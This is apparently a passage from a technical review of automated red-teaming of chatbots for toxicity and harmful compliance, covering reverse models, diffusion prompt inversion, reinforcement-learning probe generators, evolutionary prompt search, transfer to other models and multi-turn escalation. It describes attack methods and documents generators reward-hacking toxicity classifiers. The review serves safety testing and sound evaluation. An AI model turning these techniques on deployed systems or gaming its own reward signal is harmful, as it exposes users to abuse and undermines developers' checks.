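The simple reverse model almost always failed when only one exact string counted, but it did nearly as well as the refined model when any reply of the right kind counted. A toxicity test is closer to the second case, because any insult counts. But developers train models much more to refuse abuse than to avoid odd symptoms, so the 42% for harmful requests may be a better guide to how the simple method would do on a well-guarded chatbot.

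The 98.8% for exact strings is weak evidence about whether a chatbot would threaten a user unprompted, because the prompts that Li and colleagues print for this task supply the string and order the model to repeat it. The reverse model kept using this one easy strategy, an example of mode collapse. Li and colleagues then trained it for further rounds, penalising prompts that resembled the earlier ones. On ordinary web text, this led to new strategies, such as starting a passage that the target string would naturally complete. On the harmful strings, the printed examples from later rounds still asked the chatbot to repeat the string, but in different words.

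These experiments also give some evidence on whether one reply can stand for many. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues used an opening phrase that agreed to help as the target reply. Making this phrase likelier did not guarantee that harmful content would follow, so they added a second model to the reward to judge whether the full response was harmful.

Their two-stage method for broad behaviours had a more favourable result. One model writes a specific reply that shows the behaviour, and another works backwards from that reply to a prompt. In a test on ordinary conversations, this did better than training prompts directly on the judge's score. The judge typically gave a probability of about 50% that the response met the description with two stages, and 32% with one. A specific reply can therefore be a useful intermediate step even when the tester wants a whole class of replies. *Chat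 as Expected* (2020), a follow-up to the Twitter study, had already relaxed the goal more simply by accepting any reply that contained a chosen word or was similar in meaning to the target sentence.

Prompts trained against the 8B Llama model also succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with a larger Llama model, but on at most 28% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. When Li and colleagues replaced WildChat with synthetic conversations, the success rate stayed at 100% on the 8B model but fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude. WildChat may contain attacks that people wrote, and these could account for much of the transfer to the two commercial models.

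*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes a way to work backwards from a reply without training a reverse model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model typically starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. A tester can therefore fix the reply and have the model fill in the prompt. The researchers tested this on harmful requests, using prompts generated without access to the target models.

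Their analysis also gives a condition for success. Let m be the probability that a prompt generated from the chosen reply draws harmful responses above some average score. The chance that at least one of N independent prompts does so is

1 − (1 − m)^N

If the diffusion model and the target model reflect the same body of text, m is roughly the share of such prompts among all prompts that precede the chosen reply in that text. In the earlier example, this share differed between the threat and the expression of agreement.

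The attack succeeded on every request with three small open models, and on 88% with a version of Llama 3 8B given special safety training. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that the attack made 2,000 attempts per target. These results are compatible with a low success rate for each probe, because with 2,000 attempts, a 99% success rate requires an m of only about 0.23%, or one effective prompt in more than 400.

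The survey also warns that the method may be unreliable if developers removed harmful text from the diffusion model's training data, since the data would then contain few examples of what comes before a harmful reply. Developers often filter out abusive text as well, so the same problem could affect toxicity testing. Fine-tuning on pairs from BAD, as Zhang and colleagues did, would supply some of the missing examples.

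## Training a probe generator by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a probe generator on the results of its own attempts. The reward for each probe is the toxicity classifier's score for the chatbot's reply, and training makes high-reward probes more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The generator can gradually move to probes that work better than any a tester has already collected, whereas fine-tuning only teaches it to imitate the successful probes in that collection.

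### The objective and its penalty

Researchers call the generator a policy, written π, because it assigns a probability to every action it could take, here every probe it could write. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, give the usual objective as

maximise E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

E stands for the average over many probes from the generator and replies from the target model. R(y) is the toxicity score of the reply y, between 0 and 1. The other term is a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, and β sets its weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the generator with a reference model, usually the generator as it was before training:

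D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π_ref(x))

The sum runs over all probes x. It is zero if the two models give every probe the same probability, and it grows as the generator gives more probability to text that is unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model would write a certain question once in a thousand attempts, and the trained generator writes it half the time. That question adds 0.5 × log(500), or about 3.1, to the sum. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3, which is large compared with the maximum reward of 1. Gibberish is even less likely under the reference model, so it incurs a larger penalty.

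Perez and colleagues used a version of this objective on Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, starting from their fine-tuned generator. They gave each new question a reward of −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, 0.9 gives 2.3 and 0.99 gives 4.6, so the reward is highest for questions whose replies are rated as almost certainly offensive. Outputs without a question mark received −3. They gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.3, 0.35 or 0.4 and the reward term the remaining weight.

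### Collapse onto one pattern

With the strongest penalty, the generator's questions were about as difficult and varied as those crowdworkers wrote for BAD. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, compared with 3.7% for the zero-shot questions. But 78% of the generator's questions then contained the word "invisible", and most of these asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

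This narrowing to a few high-scoring patterns is called mode collapse. The pattern exposed a real weakness in the chatbot, consistent with the earlier finding that it went along with hypothetical questions about a life without consequences. At most 19% of the questions from the reinforcement-learning generators were offensive, compared with 36% in BAD, so the generators had not simply learned to ask ruder questions. But a developer who fixed the chatbot's answer to this one question would have few other failures to study.

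A reward for success alone leads to collapse because an average can never exceed its highest member. If one probe earns 0.9 and another earns 0.8, a generator that alternates between them averages 0.85, and it can improve by dropping the second. The KL penalty softens this. For a given β, the best possible policy is

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(R(x) / β)

where R(x) is the average toxicity of the replies to x. This resembles the rule that Perez and colleagues used to draw few-shot examples, with β in place of the temperature. If the reference model writes the two probes equally often, then at β = 0.1 the best policy writes the stronger one e¹, or 2.7, times as often. At β = 0.01 the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Hong and colleagues used 0.001, which in theory leaves almost nothing but the highest-scoring probes.

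In practice, the generator can stop writing one of two equally good probes, even though the formula implies that it should keep writing both. The generator learns only from the probes it writes. If it writes one more often early on, training reinforces that one more often, and the generator then writes it even more. As Hong and colleagues point out, the objective does not reward novelty. A larger β preserves variety, but it also keeps the generator close to a reference model that may be poor at provoking toxic replies. They tried several values of β, and none gave both a high success rate and high diversity.

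### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues borrowed a remedy from research on robots and video games, where a program can earn extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their curiosity-driven method adds three terms to the objective:

R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x | z) + λ₁ · B_SelfBLEU(x) + λ₂ · B_cos(x)

Here z is the generator's prompt, such as a list of three instructions for it to continue. The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Before weighting, a probe that the generator writes half the time gets a bonus of 0.69, and one that it writes once in a thousand times gets 6.9.

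The last two terms reward novelty by comparing each new probe with all those the generator wrote earlier in training. B_SelfBLEU is the negative of the new probe's word overlap with the earlier probes, and B_cos is the negative of its embedding's similarity to theirs. Hong and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 1 and the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01.

A generator can be random without producing anything new. If it picks uniformly at random among ten old probes, its entropy stays at log(10), or about 2.3, in every round, but its novelty reward falls once all ten are in the store.

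The three invented probes used earlier to explain diversity show how repeating a probe reduces its reward. A is a request for an opinion of a neighbour, B is the same request about a boss in almost the same words, and C is a request about the people next door in different words. Suppose each produces a reply with a toxicity of 0.9. A comes first, when the store is empty, so it receives the full 0.9. The table shows the reward the generator could receive for its next probe, leaving out the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. D is a new probe on another subject.

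| Next probe | Toxicity of the reply | Word overlap with A | Embedding similarity to A | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

D now gets the highest reward, even though its reply is less toxic. But a probe on a new subject that drew a perfectly civil reply would get −0.10, more than A or B. If the weight on novelty is too high, the generator can score well by writing varied questions that draw no toxic replies. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that testers must tune these weights and that the best values may depend on the target model.

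The researchers compared their curiosity-driven method with ordinary reinforcement learning, with zero-shot and few-shot prompting, and with the method from *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, which rewards variety in the target model's replies. The generator was always the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. In one test, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 continued the text. The curiosity-driven generator drew about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning did, but its probes were much more varied. Against two models that follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, its probes were more varied than those of the other methods and also drew toxic replies more often. The researchers suggest that exploration helps more with such models because their toxic replies are harder to find.

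The largest differences appeared on Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, for which each method generated 120,000 probes. The curiosity-driven generator found about 50,000 different probes whose replies scored above 0.9, while the baselines typically found about 500. Ordinary reinforcement learning was also erratic. With only the random seed changed, four runs on the OpenAI model found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such probes. All these target models are now long out of date.

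Hong and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU and embedding similarity, which their method also uses in its rewards, so some of its measured advantage came from the choice of metrics. Testing each reward term separately gives better evidence. Rewarding only low word overlap also made the probes more varied in meaning. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. Raising the sampling temperature helped much less than the novelty rewards. The number of different successful probes is also fairly independent of the two rewards, although probes that differ by one word count as different.

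### When the generator exploits the classifier

The classifier's score determines the generator's reward, so a harmless reply that the classifier mistakes for a toxic one is rewarded as much as a real insult. Exploiting such mistakes is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure.

The Llama 2 experiment by Hong and colleagues is probably an example of this. Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model had produced no toxic replies on a published set of prompts, according to a classifier trained on the ToxiGen dataset. Hong and colleagues trained their generator against the model, used the same classifier for the reward, and found 196 probes that drew replies scored as toxic. They also had 16 people spend five minutes each trying to provoke the model. None of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 0.5.

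The researchers take this as a sign that automatic testing finds failures that people miss. But if the generator wrote 40,000 probes, as in their other main tests with instructions, only about 0.5% of them succeeded. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 61% chance of finding no failures.

A bigger problem is that in most of the 14 examples the paper prints, Llama 2 politely objects that a question makes no sense. Some of its reasons are absurd. In one reply, which scored 0.99 for toxicity, it said that cats cannot be friends with people because they are not sentient. Llama 2 had been instructed to explain what was wrong with a question that made no sense. The generator may have learned that confused questions lead to statements about what some group cannot do, which a classifier trained on hate speech could mistake for demeaning statements. The other 182 replies may include real insults,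 but until someone reads them, the figure of 196 is weak evidence that Llama 2 was toxic.

Training can magnify a small flaw in a classifier. In an invented example, the reference model writes 25 successful probes equally often. Twenty draw toxic replies that score 0.90, and five draw harmless replies that score 0.99 by mistake. Before training, 80% of the flagged replies are toxic. If β is 0.02, the best policy writes each of those five probes about 90 times (e^(0.09/0.02)) as often as each of the other twenty. The five probes then make up 96% of the output, so only 4% of the flagged replies are toxic, although the average score has gone up. A classifier's precision on ordinary conversations therefore doesn't predict its precision on replies to probes from a generator trained against it.

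A tester can look for this with a second judge that plays no part in the training. If the first classifier's toxic share rises from 5% to 40% while the second judge's rises only from 4% to 6%, most of the gain is probably false. Hong and colleagues ran such checks on the replies from Dolly. The scores from two other classifiers correlated strongly with those from their own (0.95 and 0.92), but classifiers can share mistakes. They also had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies per method:

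| | Classifier: not toxic | Classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

According to this table, GPT-4 agreed with only 53% of the classifier's toxic labels (23.6 / 44.5). Hong and colleagues report a precision of 71% and a recall of 94%, and conclude that GPT-4 and the classifier are highly aligned. Those figures match the table only if "not toxic" is the class to detect and the labels on the table's axes are swapped. If the axes are mislabeled, GPT-4 agreed with 87% of the classifier's toxic labels. Depending on which labeling is correct, the generator may have exploited the classifier a great deal or hardly at all.

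Human readers can check whether flagged replies are actually toxic by labelling a random sample of them. After mode collapse, the sample will mostly contain replies to one kind of probe, so readers should also label some replies to each of the less common kinds. They should repeat the check late in training, when the generator has had more time to find the classifier's mistakes.

The choice of reward may also make exploitation less likely. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) first trained generators for a single goal each, with one of garak's detectors as the reward. These generators wrote simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. One detector looked for control codes that can interfere with a computer terminal, and a generator could satisfy it by asking for text on a coloured background. The researchers then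 trained a generator on many goals at once, with a language model as the judge and written criteria for each goal, and found few clear cases of exploitation. Because they changed both the number of goals and the type of judge, the result does not show which change helped.

### Keeping the best probe of each type

Novelty rewards depend on how a program measures similarity, and two probes with different words and embeddings can still use the same style of attack. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines diversity by risk category and attack style. It sorts probes into a grid with a row for each of 14 risk categories, such as hate or violent crime, and a column for each attack style, such as role play or slang. Each cell keeps the highest-scoring probe found so far.

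The grid comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm, but here it also supplies training data for the generators. Wang and colleagues give a generator a target category and style, and reward it partly for producing a probe that matches them. They also train several generators that specialise in different parts of the grid. Each can settle on a different approach, so covering all the cells doesn't depend on a single generator avoiding collapse.

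Wang and colleagues compare their method with REINFORCE and GFlowNet training. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992, raises the log-probability of each sampled probe in proportion to its reward. GFlowNet training is meant to make the probability of each probe proportional to its reward. If three probes had rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, REINFORCE without a penalty would tend towards writing only the first, while a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. The grid would keep all three if they were of different types.

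Proportional sampling prevents collapse onto a single probe, but a large family of similar probes can still dominate. If a thousand paraphrases of one question and one unrelated question all receive a reward of 0.9, a GFlowNet will generate a paraphrase 99.9% of the time. The grid would keep one paraphrase and the unrelated question if they fell into different cells, but only one of the two if they shared a cell.

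On a range of models that included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, Wang and colleagues report 27.63% better coverage than earlier methods and a 25.97% higher QD-Score. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a probe, and the QD-Score is normally the sum of the scores in all the cells. Ten cells with scores of 0.6 give a total of 6, while any number of excellent probes in one cell give at most 1. The gains are unsurprising, because the method trains for exactly what both measures track and the baselines had no information about the grid. The result shows that generators can learn to cover a chosen list of attack types, but it is weaker evidence that they find failures nobody thought to list.

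Most of the 14 categories concern dangers other than toxicity, such as weapons, privacy and bad medical advice. A tester interested in toxicity would need different categories, perhaps for insults, threats and contempt for particular groups. Wang and colleagues say their method works with any categories defined in this way.

### Narrowing in newer generators

Newer generators start from much stronger language models than GPT-2, but training can still make their outputs less varied. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B, which already follows detailed instructions. They used 15 training goals, most of which concerned toxicity, such as making the target model produce insults, threats or bullying. For each goal, a larger model listed specific examples and ways to disguise the request, and these lists were used to produce 36,220 different prompts for the generator.

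The best generator succeeded in 85% of attempts on the training goals, compared with 33.89% for the same model without training. On six new goals, all involving dangerous or faulty computer output, training raised its success rate only from 20.87% to 29.35%. The untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more diverse than those of the best trained generators. This loss of diversity might have been greater without the varied prompts, which already supplied much of the variety. Among the trained generators, however, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse.

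Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a reward for diversity. Some of the generators were more diverse and more successful on the new goals, but other runs became unstable and produced very poor generators. Such rewards are therefore not yet a reliable fix for larger models.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked the narrowing of attack diversity step by step. An attacker model, Qwen2.5-14B, learned to make a defender model, Phi-4-mini, comply with harmful requests, while the defender learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. The requests came from a public benchmark of dangerous behaviours, so the results are only indirectly relevant to toxicity.

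The attacker learned by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Padmakumar and colleagues also used. It writes 16 attacks for the same request, and each earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training signal for attack i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets a signal of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed, every signal is zero, even if the attacks are nearly identical. Nothing then pushes the attacker to try something else.

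To measure how much variety the attacks lost during training, Tava averaged the embedding distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means no loss. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs had values of 0.63 (95% interval 0.57–0.70), 0.61 (0.54–0.68) and 0.63 (0.57–0.70). Over the same period, the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

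The intervals cover only the choice of 26 test requests, not the variation between runs, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results. The attacks also grew longer, which tends to reduce embedding distance. Comparing attacks of similar length gave 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a smaller but still clear loss. The attacks therefore seem to have become less varied, but how much is uncertain.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then looked for what made the attacks less varied. The defender seemed a plausible cause, since it could block one kind of attack after another until few were left. Tava compared the normal setup with one where the defender never changed and one where the attacker learned at half the normal rate. The table shows how much variety remained in each, with 95% intervals.

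| Setup (one run each) | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Both models learn | 0.89 (0.79–1.00) | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) |
| Defender never changes | 0.50 (0.42–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.58) |
| Attacker learns at half the rate | 1.00 (0.91–1.08) | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) |

The attacker narrowed even against a fixed defender, which is the usual setup in a toxicity test. It narrowed sooner in that run, but one run of each kind isn't enough to establish a difference in timing. The first two setups were identical until the defender's first update, yet their values already differed by 0.16 by then.

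The reward is a more likely cause of the narrowing. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more similar to each other than the attacks as a whole were. Attacks that most resembled a previous success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others. By the end of the run in which both models learned, between 83% and 88% of the training attacks began with the same four words, much as the word "invisible" had come to dominate in 2022. Tava concludes that the narrowing appears to start with a reward for success alone, but did not test this by changing the reward. Both studies relied on a single automatic judge, so the favoured attacks may partly reflect that judge's mistakes.

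A tester who checked only shared wording would have missed the narrowing, because overlap in three-word sequences between attacks on the same request barely changed while the embedding distance fell by about half. Early checks can also mislead, because in two of the three original runs variety rose well above its starting level before it fell. Testers can keep the successful probes from every stage of training, as Hong and colleagues did when they evaluated their generators, instead of sampling only from the finished generator.

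## Evolving prompts without training a generator

Evolutionary search improves prompts without changing any model's weights. In each round, called a generation, a language model rewrites a parent prompt into several mutants. A program sends the mutants to the target model and scores the replies. The score of a prompt's reply is the prompt's fitness, and the prompt with the highest fitness goes into the next generation. What the search learns is stored in the surviving prompts, rather than in a generator's weights as in reinforcement learning.

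### EvoTox

EvoTox, a testing tool from 2025, uses a (1+λ) strategy, in which one parent prompt is compared with λ mutants (here, five) in each generation. The search starts from a question in HarmfulQA, a public collection of about 1,900 potentially harmful questions. The probe generator creates the mutants by rewriting the question five times, steering each rewrite towards a different kind of toxicity (racist, homophobic, sexist, insulting or general). Each mutant goes to the target model in a new conversation. Perspective API scores each reply in several categories, and the highest score is the mutant's fitness. The best mutant replaces the parent if it scores at least as high. After ten generations, the search has used 50 replies.

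The basic version gives the generator no feedback on how well its rewrites have done. One variant includes the parent prompt's score. Another also halves any score above 0.35, roughly the level at which early searches had stalled, so that the generator keeps trying to improve prompts that already score well. A third adds a history of the last five steps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parent scored 0.31 and the five rewrites score as follows.

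| Rewrite | Score of the reply | Score after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Without the discount, C becomes the new parent, and the generator receives its score of 0.42. If the discount affects only what the generator receives, C still becomes the parent, but the score given to the generator falls from 0.31 to 0.21, which is a reason to try something different. The developers also describe the discount as a way to reduce selection pressure. If the program selects on discounted scores, B becomes the parent instead, and the search gives up a good prompt for a chance of finding a much better one. A later rewrite that scores above 0.35 could then replace B only if it reached 0.68.

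### How well EvoTox worked

The developers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded. They paired each target with two or three generators, for eleven pairings in total, and ran every method 100 times on each. The comparison methods were random questions from HarmfulQA, two other sets of harmful requests, a set of handwritten jailbreaks, and an automatic attack called AutoDAN. AutoDAN needs the target's token probabilities, so it could not run on DeepSeek-V3.

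Every version of EvoTox beat every comparison method on every pairing, with an effect size above 0.9. This effect size is the probability that a random run of one method scores higher than a random run of the other, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no difference. The handwritten jailbreaks sometimes had higher top scores but much lower average scores.

These baselines were fairly easy to beat, because most of the prompts aim to make a model comply with a request rather than to make its reply abusive. The evaluation also didn't test 50 independent rewrites of the same question by the generator, with no selection between them. Some of EvoTox's advantage may therefore come from simply asking for hostile rewrites rather than from evolving them.

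Showing the generator the score made little difference to typical results, with or without the discount. The discounted version reached the highest peak in six of the eleven pairings (54%), but each peak is a single run out of a hundred.

Adding history made the search worse on ten of the eleven pairings. The exception was DeepSeek-V3 testing itself, where all the versions did about equally well. The developers suggest that the longer input distracted the generator. But they tried history only together with the discount, and showing the best attempts with halved scores could also have misled the generator about what works. History with true scores might do better.

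The choice of generator mattered more than its size. A version of Vicuna without safety training found more toxic replies than the target models did when used as their own generators. Racist and homophobic rewrites were selected most often, up to 32% and 30% of the time, compared with 20% if every type had been selected equally. The developers attribute this to a weakness in the models, but it could also come from Perspective, which has a record of overrating the toxicity of text about some groups.

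On the three models that ran locally, EvoTox took 22% to 35% longer than the comparison methods to run the same number of tests. The overhead is small because most of the time is usually spent waiting for the target's reply, which takes about ten seconds. A search lasts roughly ten minutes on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

Eighty-one people compared pairs of prompts for how natural they sounded, on a scale from −1 to 1. They found EvoTox's prompts slightly less fluent than the original questions (−0.14), slightly more fluent than AutoDAN's (0.13) and clearly more fluent than the handwritten jailbreaks (0.50). Agreement between raters was low, especially on the two small differences.

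Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists then rated replies for toxicity from 1 to 5. Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6, and replies to the evolved ones averaged 4.5, between "very" and "extremely" toxic. These ratings are hard to reconcile with Perspective's scores, which averaged only about 0.35 when early searches stalled. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a typical search would have found nothing toxic. The raters may have reacted to harmful content that was politely worded, or Perspective may have missed abuse, as it did with the messages to Vicuna in ToxicChat. In either case, Perspective's scores are a poor guide to how bad people would find the replies.

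### ToxSearch

EvoTox follows one line of descent at a time, while *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) evolves many prompts together, starting from 100 harmful questions. Early versions with a fixed population size soon converged on a single topic, so the population now grows. A prompt counts as elite if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far, and the program removes it if it scores 3% of the best or less. If the best score is 0.60, the cutoffs are 0.42 and 0.018. The elite threshold leaves room for weaker prompts on other topics, whereas near-copies of one prompt could fill a fixed number of places.

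The program draws parent prompts from both the elite and the rest, taking more from the elite when average toxicity is falling and more from the rest when the best score has stopped rising. Ten operators rewrite a single prompt, for instance by replacing one word or rephrasing the whole question, and two more combine a pair of prompts.

Shelar and Desell ran the search ten times, using Llama 3.1 8B as both the target and the generator. They concluded that small wording changes made the best use of a limited budget. When the generator replaced single words, between 5.6% and 6.3% of its attempts produced an elite prompt. Broader changes to style or phrasing did worse, partly because the generator often refused or didn't follow its instructions.

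One kind of broad rewriting is an exception. The operator borrowed from EvoTox, which shows the generator the ten best prompts and their scores, produced an elite prompt in 8.3% of attempts, the highest rate of any operator, although 44% of its attempts were unusable. The paper criticizes it for lowering toxicity by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.06 for word replacement, but it was measured against the best of the ten prompts, a much harder standard than the single parent used for word replacement. The ranking of operators by how often they produced elite prompts is uncertain, because only one pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and that pair did not include this operator.

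One of the two ways of combining prompts joined similar sentences from both parents. It never gave an unusable result, but about three quarters of its output seems to have been duplicates, and only 2% became elite.

All twelve operators lowered toxicity on average. Progress came from selecting the few rewrites that did better than their parents.

### Moving prompts to other models

Shelar and Desell then took the 437 different elite prompts from all ten runs and sent each of them once to six other models.

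| Model | Average toxicity | Fall from the source model | Refused or invalid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | – | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 30% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 39% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 44% | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 45% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 54% | 43.9% |

(The paper once labels both Llama 3.2 models "1B". The rows here follow its discussion, which gives the 3B model the lowest average.)

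Toxicity fell by about half on four of the six models and by less on Qwen and Mistral. The 3B Llama model had the lowest average toxicity, and both small Llama models refused far more often than the rest. These results are evidence against the paper's conclusion that prompts transferred best within the Llama family. Similar architecture evidently mattered less than safety training. Some prompts kept much of their effect, and the highest scores on the six models ranged from 0.40 to 0.54.

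The averages don't show how much of this toxicity the evolution caused. Measuring that would require sending the 100 original questions to the same six models. A benchmark built from probes developed against one model will also tend to make that model look worse than the others.

### The bias in reporting the highest score

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will overstate how toxic the target model usually is. Suppose that every prompt in a search is equally good, and that the scores of the replies follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of 50 scores will then be about

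0.30 + 2.25 × 0.10 ≈ 0.52

on average, and the highest of 1,000 will be about 0.62. The search has made no progress at all, yet its best score has risen well above 0.30. Both EvoTox and ToxSearch let a lucky score stand, because neither tests a surviving prompt again. ToxSearch also keeps the higher score when the same prompt turns up twice.

This bias affects the other results too. A parent chosen for a lucky score will tend to have mutants that score lower, even if they are just as effective, which may partly explain why every operator in ToxSearch seemed to lower toxicity. The transfer results compare the scores that got prompts selected on Llama 3.1 8B with new scores on the other models. Some of the drop would probably have appeared even if the researchers had sent the 437 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B again.

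Searching for the highest score is defensible because red teaming looks for the worst case, which Shelar and Desell give as their aim. A toxic reply that occurs once in fifty attempts is still a failure, but the highest score doesn't show how often failures happen. EvoTox's comparison with random questions is more reliable than its raw scores because it uses each method's best result from 50 attempts.

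Comparing methods by their single best result from several runs is riskier, because one lucky run can decide the outcome. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tested ToxSearch-S, a version of ToxSearch that sorts similar prompts into groups, or species, and lets the groups evolve side by side. The highest toxicity in five runs of ToxSearch-S was 0.73, against 0.47 in five runs of ToxSearch. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) later compared the peaks of seven runs per method, with about 1,000 evaluations in each run. It found no significant difference, and the median peak was slightly lower for ToxSearch-S. Seven runs per method could be too few to detect a modest advantage, but there was no sign of the large one reported earlier.

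To correct this, a tester can wait until after the search, sample perhaps 100 new replies to each of the best prompts, and report the induction success rate without counting the replies that led to the prompts' selection. Ten prompts would take only 1,000 replies. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) lists repeated sampling as future work.

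### Toxicity or compliance

Both tools start from questions that already ask for something harmful, and several of their operators make the request more hostile. Writing a hateful paragraph on request is a different failure from insulting a user who asked about the weather, so the search may measure compliance as much as a tendency towards abuse. The transfer results show that these overlap. The model that refused most often had the lowest average toxicity, although the two models with the lowest refusal rates were not the two with the lowest toxicity.

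However, a chatbot can comply with a harmful request and still get a toxicity score close to zero if its answer is calm. In the EvoTox experiments, AutoDAN drew the fewest refusals, but the replies it drew were much less toxic than those EvoTox found. People also ask chatbots for abusive text about others, so a developer needs to know whether the model will supply it.

The objection is much stronger against newer work that changes the fitness score. In their study of incremental speciation, Shelar and Desell replaced Perspective, which is due to close, with the "illicit" score from OpenAI's moderation service. That score rewards replies that help with wrongdoing, even polite ones, so the results provide little evidence about insults or threats.

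A tester who wants non-toxic prompts that get toxic replies could start from ordinary questions and discard any rewrite that is itself toxic. The search would probably find fewer failures, because this filter would rule out most of the directions in which EvoTox steers its rewrites. Neither tool's main experiments included this setup.

### Evolution compared with reinforcement learning

An evolutionary search can produce a result after a few dozen replies from the target, whereas Hong and colleagues used 40,000 or more probes in several of their reinforcement-learning tests. The difference matters when the target is slow or each reply costs money. A typical run of ToxSearch-S took 12.8 hours for 1,000 evaluations, or about 46 seconds each. At that rate, 40,000 evaluations would take about three weeks. Shelar and Desell cut the 12.8 hours to 4 by splitting the work among four processes.

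Each evolutionary search starts again from its seed questions, whereas a trained generator can write thousands more probes without further searching. Training one is therefore easier to justify if the tester needs a large set of probes or expects to test the same chatbot for months.

Neither reinforcement learning nor evolution needs the target model's weights. Reinforcement learning requires the generator's weights and the hardware to train it, while evolution can use a generator that the tester reaches only through a website or paid service. However, the generator must comply with requests to write the prompts. In ToxSearch, more than half of the attempts with some operators were unusable. Training could make a generator less likely to refuse.

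Evolved prompts also tend to remain readable, because each one is a language model's rewrite of a human question. A generator trained with reinforcement learning needs a penalty to keep it from drifting into gibberish. Readable prompts can still be openly hostile, so readability alone does not make them good tests of how a chatbot handles harmless-looking input.

Evolved prompts lose variety, as those from trained generators do. In the study of incremental speciation, the highest-scoring prompts became more alike during the search under all five methods tested, including the four that sorted prompts into species. With one of these, 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts in the top score band came from a single seed question. Running a separate search from each seed, as EvoTox does, at least prevents the descendants of one seed from displacing the others. For a quick check of a new chatbot version,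 a hundred such searches would need 5,000 replies and no training. Reinforcement learning is more attractive when replies take little time or money to generate and the tester wants many more probes than there are good seed questions.

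## Probing over several turns

Most of the probes described so far were single messages, but people usually talk to a chatbot for longer. If a turn is one message x and one reply y, the chatbot draws its reply in turn i from

p(yᵢ | x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

In a conversation of several turns, each reply depends on the chatbot's own earlier replies as well as on the user's messages. A slightly rude reply becomes part of the input for the next one, so the conversation can gradually become abusive even if every message in it would pass a filter.

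In an example from *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) sent DialoGPT five non-toxic questions, both in separate chats and in one conversation. In the separate chats, no reply scored above 0.45 for toxicity on Perspective. In the conversation, the scores rose from 0.16 to 0.30 over the first four turns, and the fifth reply scored 0.67. The fourth reply used a rude expression about a sports team, and the fifth reused part of it in a remark about Jews.

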